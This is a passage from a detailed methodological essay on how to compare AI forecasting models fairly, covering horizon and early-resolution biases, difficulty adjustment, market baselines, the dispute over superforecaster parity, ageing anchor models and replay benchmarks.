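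Copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions in this test, and Gemini 3 Pro also had the best score. If it misread some questions in the same way when forecasting and when resolving, its score would be too good. Each wrong outcome changes the paired difference on that question by twice the distance between the two models' forecasts. If 2% of outcomes were wrong, all in Gemini's favour, and its forecasts on those questions differed from GPT-5's by 0.2, the errors would account for 0.008 of its 0.015 lead. There is no evidence that this happened, and the two wrong outcomes in the expert's sample went in opposite directions. A resolver built on a model that is not being tested would reduce the risk.

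Human reviewers could focus on disputed questions. Checking the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take about 28 hours, but would miss the mistakes that all three agents made.

### Asking ten times as many questions

Suppose an automatic system raises the supply in the first example from 36 questions a day to 360, with the same mix of delays. The number of resolved questions then reaches 785 on day 14 instead of day 52, and 4,906 on day 39 instead of day 179. With 3,600 questions a day, it would reach 785 on day 8.

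Adding questions cannot make that date earlier than day 7, because the shortest delay in the example is seven days. Extra questions also help less if they concern the same events as the old ones, because the effective number of questions then grows more slowly than the total. The earlier the evaluator stops, the more the result depends on questions with short horizons. On day 14, all 840 resolved questions in the tenfold example are 7-day questions.

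## What is lost when only early-resolving questions count

In the example with 36 questions a day, one-week questions are a third of those asked but about two thirds of those resolved by day 50. Events that happened are also overrepresented in the early record, because a question can resolve on the day the event occurs, but if the event doesn't occur, the question usually stays open until the deadline. Having too many short questions does no harm if the same forecaster is better at both one week and one year, but having too many events that happened can reverse a ranking even then.

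### Short horizons fill the early record

Suppose that model A's Brier score is 0.01 better than model B's on 7-day questions, the same on 30-day questions and 0.02 worse on 90-day questions. Over equal numbers of each, B is better by 0.0033. But on day 90 none of the 90-day questions has resolved, so A has an expected lead of 0.0058. If the disagreement between the models' forecasts is 0.10, an evaluator who tests the gap that day has about a two-in-three chance of finding A significantly better. Asking more questions each day would make that wrong finding more likely. A's expected lead lasts until day 173, when about 4,700 questions have resolved.

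Each ForecastBench dataset question has eight horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, and three, five and ten years. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared forecasting agents on 200 of these questions, from the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025, using outcomes known by 10 April 2026. Only the three shortest horizons had come due by then, so the comparison used 591 of a possible 1,600 outcomes. The 180-day forecasts from the October round came due two weeks later, and the ten-year forecasts will come due in 2035.

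### Events that happen resolve first

Some questions take the form "Will X happen by 31 December?" If such questions are asked on 1 January, and each event has a 50% chance of happening during the year, spread evenly over the months, about an eighth of the questions will have resolved "yes" after three months. The rest will still be open.

The table follows 800 such questions. Model A correctly answers 50% to each of them and model B answers 70%.

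| Date | Resolved "yes" | Resolved "no" | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 30 June | 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 30 September | 300 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| After the deadline | 400 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

B appears far better than A all year but proves worse once the deadline passes. A significance test would not reveal this beforehand, because B beats A by the same 0.16 on every resolved question. Even a model that answered 100% to everything would have a perfect score until the last day of the year, because questions resolve early only when the event happens.

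The direction of the bias depends on how the question is worded. A question such as "Will the government survive until December?" can resolve "no" at any time but "yes" only at the deadline, so early resolutions favour low forecasts. Most forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and their early resolutions favour high forecasts. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds would favour neither high nor low forecasts overall.

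Adding new questions every day reduces the bias slowly. After two years of daily questions like those in the table, all the questions from the first year have resolved, half of them "yes". About a quarter of the questions from the second year have resolved, all of them "yes". Of all resolved questions, 60% are then "yes", and a model that always answers 60% scores better than one that correctly answers 50%. After three years, the share of "yes" is still 56%.

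The simplest remedy is to score questions by their scheduled closing date instead of the date they resolve. On 31 March the evaluator would count only questions with deadlines up to 31 March, and would set aside the 100 known outcomes until the end of the year. This delays scoring, but those outcomes then enter the record together with the "no" outcomes. ForecastBench's dataset questions are automatically scored this way, because each one concerns the value of a data series on a fixed date or over a fixed period.

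Paleka and colleagues recommend the equivalent rule for replay, which is to keep only questions for which every possible resolution could be checked by the time of the evaluation. Otherwise, a model can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that a question was included. One of their examples is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.

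An evaluator who cannot wait for the deadlines can include the open questions at their current market probability. The paired difference in Brier score, (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X), is linear in the outcome X, so replacing X with an accurate probability leaves the expected gap unchanged. On 31 March in the example, 300 of the 700 open questions will still resolve "yes", so an accurate market would price them at about 43%. The average paired difference over all 800 questions is then

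(100 × (−0.16) + 700 × 0.2 × (1.2 − 2 × 3/7))/800 = 0.04,

which is the lead that A will have after the deadline. As with ForecastBench's open market questions, however, the estimate favours whichever model agrees with the market, even if the market is wrong.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reanalyses ForecastBench using 200 market questions chosen because they had resolved by 10 April, whatever their deadlines. Only 12% resolved "yes", so at most about 24 could have resolved early because the event happened. If 12 did, leaving them out would reduce the share of "yes" outcomes from 12% to about 6%.

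### Comparisons within a question and between questions

Whether forecasts of the more distant future are less accurate depends on what is compared. Suppose that someone forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow and whether a new state will join the United Nations within a year, and that they give the correct probabilities, 50% and 2%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 for the rain question and 0.02 for the United Nations question, so the question with the longer horizon gets the better score. But a forecast on the United Nations question made a week before the deadline would have a better expected score than one made a year before, so within that question a longer horizon goes with a worse score.

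Both patterns appear in human forecasts. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists. On both platforms, forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate when made closer to the resolution. When different questions were compared, those with longer horizons had slightly better scores on PredictionBook, with a correlation of −0.05 between horizon and Brier score. On Metaculus the correlation was −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Pooling all forecasts regardless of question gave correlations of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

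We cannot tell from these data how far ahead people can forecast. niplav fitted curves to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. For the pooled Metaculus forecasts, one type of curve gave 3.6 years and another gave one day.

The same confusion can affect comparisons of AI models. If model A wins on a set of one-week questions and model B on a set of one-year questions, the cause may be the subjects of the questions, perhaps because the short ones were about football and the long ones about elections. An evaluator can avoid this in two ways. Prophet Arena collects repeated forecasts of the same event as it approaches, although the available information changes between forecasts. ForecastBench collects forecasts on one day about the same data series at several future dates, which keeps the information the same but allows the outcome to differ.

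### Whether rankings change with the horizon

Prophet Arena schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the closing time. An event that closes in eight days gets forecasts eight, four, two and one days before closing, and so on down to a minimum interval. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* plots average Brier scores by time to resolution for several leading models and the market price. Scores generally improved as resolution approached. Several models did better than the market far from resolution but worse close to it.

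*LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes this reversal to markets taking in breaking news faster than the models do. Another possible cause is that the models habitually move their forecasts towards 50%, which worsens their scores most when the outcome is nearly settled. If the true probability is 55% and a model answers 53%, the error adds only 0.0004 to its expected Brier score. If the true probability is 97% and the model answers 90%, the error adds 0.0049. The models gave lower probabilities than the market to events that went on to happen, but this fits both explanations, because a forecaster with older news would do the same.

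The mix of events may also partly explain the reversal. Only events that Prophet Arena added long before they closed have early forecasts, and 76% of the events in the full set were sports. The reversal is between models and a market, so it does not show that two models change rank relative to each other.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict returns on large American companies' shares over eight horizons, from one to 126 trading days (about six months), using only information from before each forecast. A 30-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task scored 54.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 52.4 for GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model. The trained model led at horizons of up to 10 trading days, but GLM-5.3 led at 21 days and beyond. An evaluator who had stopped after two weeks would have chosen the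 wrong model for the longer forecasts.

The result may not carry over to probability forecasts. A predicted return scores well if it has the right direction and about the right size, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported what later happened. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only 232 short tasks and 164 long ones. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be about 2.0 points for short tasks and 2.3 for long ones, as large as the trained model's overall lead.

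Two studies of much shorter horizons also found that the top-ranked model changed. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scores models' estimates of economic statistics relative to the consensus of professional forecasters, which is set at zero. When the score used the median of each model's estimates over the last day before publication, GPT-5 fell from +0.004 to −0.017 and Qwen3-235B moved ahead at −0.007. Both changes were within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell much further, from −0.029 to −0.132, which put it below a simple statistical model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini was the best language model at predicting the risk of power cuts 3 and 6 hours ahead, and GPT-4.1 was the best at 12 hours, but the two models' best scores were almost the same.

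Such changes are hard to confirm because the evaluator must subtract one noisy gap from another. If n questions are split equally between two horizons, the difference between the two gaps has twice the standard error of the overall gap. Detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score between the two gaps therefore takes four times as many questions as detecting an overall gap of 0.01. With a disagreement of 0.10, the evaluator needs about 3,140 questions instead of 785.

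### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The longest forecast horizons come from a tournament for human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions concerned the next few years, and others the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was significant.

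This result shows that the accurate short-term forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the long-term risks. It does not measure their long-term accuracy, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100, so they could still turn out to be better long-term forecasters than the others.

The test could also have missed a moderate relationship. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, and noise in the accuracy scores lowers the observed correlation. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores on the 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over about eight when the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

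The resolved questions also show how much a short record can depend on the topics of its questions. Superforecasters and experts had almost the same accuracy overall, but on four questions about AI progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. A tournament with more early questions about AI would have made the experts look better.

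### When short questions are the better guide

The case for relying on short questions is that forecasting at any horizon draws on many of the same skills, such as finding out how often similar events have happened, weighing conflicting reports and avoiding overconfidence. Short questions also provide thousands of outcomes in the time that long ones provide a few dozen, and a precise measurement of a related skill may be more useful than a very noisy measurement of the skill of interest.

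Questions that resolve early may reward things other than forecasting skill. When an event is close, the answer may already be in the news, so the model with the faster search tool wins. When little can change before the deadline, a forecaster can do well by assuming that nothing will. Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

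Some of ForecastBench's dataset questions also give a better reasoner little opportunity to stand out. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, every method did about as well as chance on share prices, and all of them did quite well on questions about armed conflict and Wikipedia because nearly all of those had the same answer.

The disagreement comes down to one quantity, the correlation between the true gap at one week and the true gap at one year across pairs of models. Call it the transfer correlation. If it is 1, short questions measure exactly what matters at one year. If it is 0, they are useless for that purpose. For any value in between, the observed gap on n one-week questions has a correlation with the true one-year gap of

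transfer correlation × √(τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between models and σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference on one question. For a gap observed on one-year questions, the same formula applies without the transfer correlation.

Suppose the true gaps between models have a standard deviation of 0.01 in Brier score, the models' forecasts differ by 0.10, and the events have near-even odds. The table compares 2,000 resolved one-week questions with a smaller number of resolved one-year questions.

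| One-year questions resolved | Their correlation with the true one-year gap | One-week questions are the better guide if the transfer correlation exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The one-week record is a better guide to one-year forecasting skill than a record of only 50 one-year outcomes, even if one-week and one-year skill are only moderately related, but with 500 one-year outcomes it is better only if the two skills are almost the same.

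Many short questions cannot make up for weak transfer. If the transfer correlation is 0.8 and the gaps are normally distributed, the model that leads on 2,000 one-week questions is truly better at one year about 79% of the time. An unlimited number of one-week questions would raise this only to 80%.

Nobody has published a transfer correlation for current models between one week and one year, but ForecastBench is now producing the data to calculate one. The 365-day forecasts from the two rounds in the reanalysis came due in October and November 2026. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

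1. Choose entries that forecast the same dataset questions at both horizons, and score them separately at 7 and 365 days.
2. Correlate the two sets of scores.
3. Correlate the scores on two random halves of the questions at each horizon, as Vaticinus Research did, to see how much of the variation is noise.
4. Divide the correlation from step 2 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities from step 3, each adjusted to the full number of questions.

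For example, if scores at the two horizons have a correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.45, or about 0.89. Noise in the scores would then account for most of the gap between the observed correlation and 1.

The entries should have similar accuracy, because a set that includes very weak models will show a high correlation at any pair of horizons. The data should also cover many forecasting dates, because a random split would not reveal a shock that affected a whole round. Replay could add dates, but only for one-year periods that began after the models' training data ended.

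### Reweighting by horizon

Until the transfer correlation is known, an evaluator can at least correct the mix of horizons. The evaluator first decides how much each horizon should count, for example a third each for 7, 30 and 90 days. The overall gap is then the weighted average of the gaps at each horizon. If the paired differences are equally noisy at every horizon, the effective number of questions is

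1/Σ (target share² / number resolved at that horizon).

The sum is large when a horizon has a substantial target share but few resolved questions. The table applies the formula to the example with 36 questions a day. Its last two columns show the minimum detectable difference for a disagreement of 0.10.

| Day | 7-day resolved | 30-day resolved | 90-day resolved | Total | Effective number after reweighting | Detectable, unweighted | Detectable, reweighted |
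|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1,020 | 744 | 24 | 1,788 | 205 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1,116 | 840 | 120 | 2,076 | 864 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 120 | 1,356 | 1,080 | 360 | 2,796 | 2,026 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 180 | 2,076 | 1,800 | 1,080 | 4,956 | 4,584 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

On day 92, a third of the result depends on 24 questions, and reweighting loses almost nine tenths of the information. By day 180, the loss is below a tenth. The actual loss is probably somewhat higher in the early weeks, because models may disagree more about distant events, which would make the scarce 90-day questions noisier than the rest.

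Reweighting is worthwhile only if the gap between the models changes with the horizon. If A leads B by the same amount at every horizon, the unweighted average is correct and weights only add noise. If evaluators report the gap and its margin of error at each horizon, readers can apply the weights that suit their use.

Discarding questions to balance the mix loses more precision than weighting them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* discarded events to balance subjects rather than horizons, to check whether the large share of sports affected its results. Cutting the set from 816 events to 152, with equal numbers from four categories, widened the margin of error on Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.009 to 0.020. The order of the five models shown did not change. Weighting the categories equally in the full set of 1,367 events would have left an effective sample size of about 560.

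Evaluators can avoid most of this loss by asking the long-horizon questions first. For example, they could ask 36 questions a day for 120 days, with a 90-day horizon for the first 40 days, a 30-day horizon for the next 40 and a 7-day horizon for the last 40. By day 130, all 4,320 questions would have resolved, 1,440 at each horizon. Asking an even mix every day would give 3,156 resolved questions by the same date, with an effective sample size of about 2,500 after reweighting the horizons equally. But under the planned schedule, no questions resolve before day 71, and each horizon covers a different period of news.

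Weighting cannot make up for horizons at which no questions have resolved, such as the five longest in the ForecastBench reanalysis. It also cannot correct the bias that arises when questions resolve early only if the event happens. In the example with 800 questions, every question resolved by 31 March is a "yes", so any weighted average of their scores still favours the model that answered 70%.

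## Comparing models that answered different questions

Reweighting by horizon works when both models answered the same questions, but models released months apart may not share any. Bastani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, has no questions in common with the superforecasters, who made their ForecastBench forecasts in July 2024. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, an evaluator has to separate their accuracy from the difficulty of their questions.

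### How easier questions help a worse model

Suppose a benchmark has easy questions about nearly certain events and hard ones about events with roughly even odds. Model A is better than model B on both kinds, but most of A's questions are hard and most of B's are easy.

| Model | Brier score, easy questions | Brier score, hard questions | Share of easy questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.200 |
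| B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 75% | 0.113 |

B appears better by almost 0.09, although it is worse by 0.01 on easy questions and by 0.02 on hard ones. Adding more questions in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

People on forecasting platforms can produce this effect by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) therefore standardised each Brier score by subtracting the average score on that question and dividing by the standard deviation. This adjusts for the question's difficulty, but it makes the result depend on who else answered. A model compared with the stronger forecasters of 2026 would get a worse standardised score than an equally good model compared with those of 2024.

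Models can also skip questions within a round. According to Dominus, ForecastBench lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions, and it enters 50% for each missing forecast. Metaculus ranks tournament bots by total score instead of average score. In the spring 2026 tournament, a bot that answered only 51 questions came 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Ranking by total score rewards participation as well as accuracy, but it stops a bot from winning through luck on a few questions.

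### The two-way model for dataset questions

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = question effect + model effect + noise.

The question effect measures how hard the question was for everyone, and the model effect measures how much worse or better the model scores than others would on the same questions. Nobody observes either effect directly, but an evaluator can find the values that fit all the scores best:

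1. Set each question effect to the average score on that question.
2. Subtract the question effects from each model's scores. The average of the remainders is the model effect.
3. Subtract the model effects from the scores and recalculate the question effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The fit stays the same if the evaluator adds 0.01 to every question effect and subtracts 0.01 from every model effect, so only differences between model effects are meaningful. The evaluator can therefore set one model's effect to zero.

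In the following example, models A and C share no questions, but B answered all four.

| Question | A | B | C | Question effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | – | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | – | 0.225 |
| 3 | – | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| 4 | – | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.085 |
| Average score | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.050 | |
| Model effect | −0.03 | 0 | −0.02 | |

A beat B by an average of 0.03 on questions 1 and 2, while C beat B by only 0.02 on questions 3 and 4. The statistical model therefore puts A ahead of C by 0.01, even though C has a much better average score. The evaluator then adds the average question effect, 0.125, to each model effect to get adjusted Brier scores of 0.095 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.105 for C.

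The calculation assumes that B is equally good, relative to the others, on both pairs of questions. If questions 3 and 4 cover a subject that suits B and improves its scores on them by 0.02, C's true advantage over B is 0.04, and C is better than A. If no chain of shared questions connects two models, the two-way model cannot compare them.

### How error grows along a chain

The estimated gap between A and C is the difference between two measured gaps. The errors in those gaps come from different questions, so their variances add. If every link in a chain has the same standard error, the standard error over k links is √k times that of one link. The table assumes that neighbouring models' forecasts differ by 0.10 and that events are near even odds.

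| Links | Detectable gap in Brier score, 500 questions per link | Questions per link to detect 0.01 | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 785 | 785 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

A chain loses less precision when neighbouring models are similar. Suppose the first and last models disagree by 0.20, and the two models in each of the four links between them disagree by 0.10. A chain that uses 2,000 questions is then as precise as a direct comparison on 500.

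ForecastBench has many intermediate models, and averaging over them removes much of the noise from any one of them, but not the luck in A's and C's results on their own questions.

### The market price as a shared opponent

On market questions, ForecastBench can avoid long chains because every question has a price. On its tournament leaderboard, which allows search tools and shows models the price, it subtracts the market's own Brier score:

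adjusted score = (model's forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)².

A model's score is the paired difference between its error and the market's (model minus market), using the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative score means the model was more accurate than the market. Because every model is compared with the market, only two links are needed to compare any two models, one from each model to the market, however many years separate their releases.

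ForecastBench also has a baseline leaderboard for models that are not given tools or market prices. On this leaderboard, it applies the two-way model to market questions as well. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the market price would be an unfair reference for these models, and that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

ForecastBench calculates its published figures by adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions to the adjusted score and converting the sum to the Brier Index. This average changes as questions resolve, so index figures published on different dates are not comparable. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August while their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Their forecasts had not changed, but the average difficulty had risen from 0.056 to 0.077.

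### Tests of the adjustment

Nobody knows the true skill of real models, so the institute tested its method on simulated forecasters. Dominus reports the rank correlation between true skill and each kind of score. The last column converts each correlation into the typical (root-mean-square) error in a ranking of 100 forecasters.

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill | Typical error in rank |
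|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 12 places |
| Peer score (relative to others on the same question) | 0.81 | 18 places |
| Brier skill score (relative to a reference forecast) | 0.78 | 19 places |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 24 places |

Adjustment halves the typical error in rank, but the remaining error is still far too large for ranking models with similar accuracy. The result also depends on how the simulation generated its questions and forecasts, although in some scenarios a question's difficulty for the market differed from its difficulty for the forecasters.

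Subtracting the market's score is neutral only if a forecaster's expected lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus checked this assumption on 423,396 real forecasts. For each one-unit increase in the market's Brier score on a question, the average forecaster's score increased by only 0.67. Dominus concludes that forecasters make up about a third of the difference on questions that are hard for the market. But caution could produce the same result. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question, so their score wouldn't increase at all with the market's.

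A second test grouped the questions by market price, which is known before the outcome. Compared with the market, forecasters did best when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The average scores in the extreme groups differed by 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. The forecasters' caution may also explain this, because forecasts that lean towards 50% lose most when the outcome is nearly settled.

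Whatever the cause, the adjustment therefore gives a cautious model a worse score if more of its questions are nearly settled. The effect is very small for the superforecasters. Among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market, the groups differed by 0.013. When Dominus used these entries to correct for the superforecasters' mix of questions, the superforecasters' score changed from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

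### Copied prices

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't show whether a model made its own forecast. A model that submits the market price gets an adjusted score close to zero. Dominus calculates that submitting the price shown in the prompt, which is ten days old by the due date, would give a Brier Index of 70.93. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better.

ForecastBench tests its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, their median index is 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, the median is 68.1, still lower than the models would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. In Brier score, the difference between the two medians is about 0.13. By comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years apart, was 0.03 on the tournament leaderboard in October 2025. Comparing a model that saw prices with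 one that did not would therefore mostly measure the effect of including the price in the prompt.

Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was that close on 67% of its questions. These matches don't prove copying, because half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would also give similar answers. The superforecasters could see the prices too, and some discussed them in their explanations.

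### The dispute over superforecaster parity

In the original ForecastBench comparison, Karger and colleagues had superforecasters and models answer the same questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. Later models have been compared with those human forecasts, which 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of the market questions they forecast had resolved by August 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues still put the superforecasters ahead of the best AI systems, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 against 0.103.

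In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this important because such questions often require judgement about one-off events.

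These p-values are consistent with a large difference. The intervals Dominus gives for each entry's lead over the market imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions. Cassi's lead of 0.005 therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.020 to +0.029. If the superforecasters were truly better by 0.02, a one-sided test would fail to detect the difference about half the time. The dataset scores make up half of the overall score. Even if they had no error, the minimum detectable difference in the overall score would be 0.017, as large as the gap on the leaderboard in March.

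The institute acknowledged in its announcement that its statistical extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that many of the intervals overlap. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that are still improving with a two-year-old sample of human work. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections still deserve consideration on their merits.

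In 2024, the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts. Good Judgment argues that teams do better, and reports that each question had about eight forecasters on average, compared with at least 16 in its own projects. If Good Judgment is right, the result shows parity with superforecasters as ForecastBench tested them, which is a lower standard than their best work. But the human entry was the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's.

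Good Judgment also objects that AI developers now know which data series the dataset questions use and can prepare for them, whereas the questions were new to the superforecasters. The difficulty adjustment cannot correct for this, because if all recent models have prepared equally well, their scores improve together and the improvement appears in the two-way model as better forecasting.

The objection to extrapolation applies differently to dataset and market questions. On dataset questions, a chain of intermediate models links 2024 to 2026. On market questions, the link is the market price, which assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in both years. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the recent AI systems were scored against a harder benchmark, so their scores understate their progress.

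Good Judgment adds that its client work has not shown language models to be as good as superforecasters, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that began in November 2024 had fewer than 15 outcomes by July 2026. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market gave it a little over 90%. Their correct forecast earned a Brier score less than 0.01 better than the market's on that question.

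Metaculus compares humans and bots on the same questions, so the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. According to Good Judgment, professionals had won every Metaculus competition by a large margin, but their leads in spring and summer 2026 were small and not statistically significant. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in the spring and six in the summer, according to Wilson. These results support the claim that AI systems have come close to top human forecasters, but about 100 questions a season are too few to show that the two are equal.

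The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared publicly by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November after conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July announcement as evidence that AI matches top human forecasters.

A new round would have humans and current models answer the same questions, so no extrapolation would be needed, but the results would still be noisy. With 250 market questions near even odds and a disagreement of 0.10, the minimum detectable difference is 0.018 once every question has resolved. Good Judgment expects the new comparison to go out of date, as the old one did, unless superforecasters take part continuously.

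### Old models as anchors

An evaluator could avoid a chain of intermediate models by keeping an old model running and giving it every new question. Each new model would then share all its questions with the old one. But a model's training data ends on a fixed date, so the old model's knowledge becomes more outdated every month. A new model may beat it by reasoning better or just by knowing about more recent events, such as the result of the last election.

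Metaculus observes that models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages. Search tools should reduce the effect, because they supply recent news to both old and new models.

The two-way model cannot separate steady ageing from progress. Suppose that every model's score gets worse by b for each year after its release. For a question asked at time t and a model released at time r,

score = question effect + model effect + b(t − r)

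= (question effect + bt) + (model effect − br).

The method estimates only the two brackets, so those estimates include the effect of ageing. Each year's models seem better than the last year's by b even if they are equally good when new, and no number of questions would reveal the mistake. If b is 0.02, a chain of four links, each between models released six months apart, shows an improvement of 0.04 that is due entirely to ageing.

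ForecastBench excludes models from its estimates of question difficulty once their training data is more than a year old. Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one. It compares models using head-to-head differences in log score and sets GPT-4o's skill to zero as a reference point, which doesn't affect the gaps between models. The newer of two models always has more recent training data when they answer the same questions, which biases the comparison in its favor. A one-year limit reduces this bias if forecasts worsen slowly at first and faster later as training data gets older, but the bias remains if they worsen at a steady rate.

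Market questions on the tournament leaderboard avoid this problem because traders keep the price up to date. The only ageing that affects a model's score against the market is the model's own, which should be similar for models scored over the same range of ages.

Whether to remove the effect of more recent knowledge depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model to use today benefits from recent knowledge as much as from better reasoning. A researcher who wants to know whether models have become better forecasters can reduce the difference in knowledge by giving the models the same up-to-date research.

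A developer may also withdraw an old model. Nobody can then ask it new questions, but the forecasts it has already made can still be scored, so its comparison with models from the same rounds becomes more precise as outcomes arrive. Later models can be compared with it only through other models. An evaluator who expects a withdrawal can run the old anchor and its replacement on the same questions. With a disagreement of 0.10, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take 785 shared questions, or four rounds of ForecastBench's 250 dataset questions. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can keep the model running, but its knowledge will still become outdated.

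## Comparing models without waiting for new outcomes

The market price and the two-way model can link old forecasts to new ones, but both still require outcomes that arrive after the models answer. An evaluator who cannot wait can score forecasts against outcomes that already exist (replay), substitute a market price for the missing outcome, or check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Only replay measures accuracy directly, and it works only if the models can neither find nor remember what happened.

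### How a replay hides the outcome

FutureSearch compared its nine agents on part of BTF-3, the third edition of its benchmark Bench to the Future. The set now has 2,386 resolved questions, according to FutureSearch. Of these, 2,015 are yes-or-no questions and the rest ask for a number. The company saved tens of thousands of web pages for each question before it resolved. Agents search the saved pages through a tool called RetroSearch, which works as follows:

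1. It sends the agent's query to today's Google.
2. It looks up each result in its store of saved pages and drops those it does not have.
3. A language model writes new snippets from the saved text.
4. The agent receives the snippets in the usual format of a results page.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per forecast, or roughly $2,000 for one agent to answer all 1,907 questions then in the set. Scores arrive within hours. A live benchmark that asks 36 questions a day, with the mix of delays used earlier, would need about 14 weeks to collect 2,015 resolved questions. FutureSearch's chief executive says in an interview with The Transcript Desk, *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that the company evaluated Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release.

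Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FABench, contains 287 questions, including the one about British growth, all asked as of 1 July 2026. Half the search results come from old versions of Wikipedia articles and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. The rest come from a live search. A language model that is given neither the question nor the answer checks each live page and withholds any that contain information from after 1 July or whose date remains unclear. In the runs that used only live search, it withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

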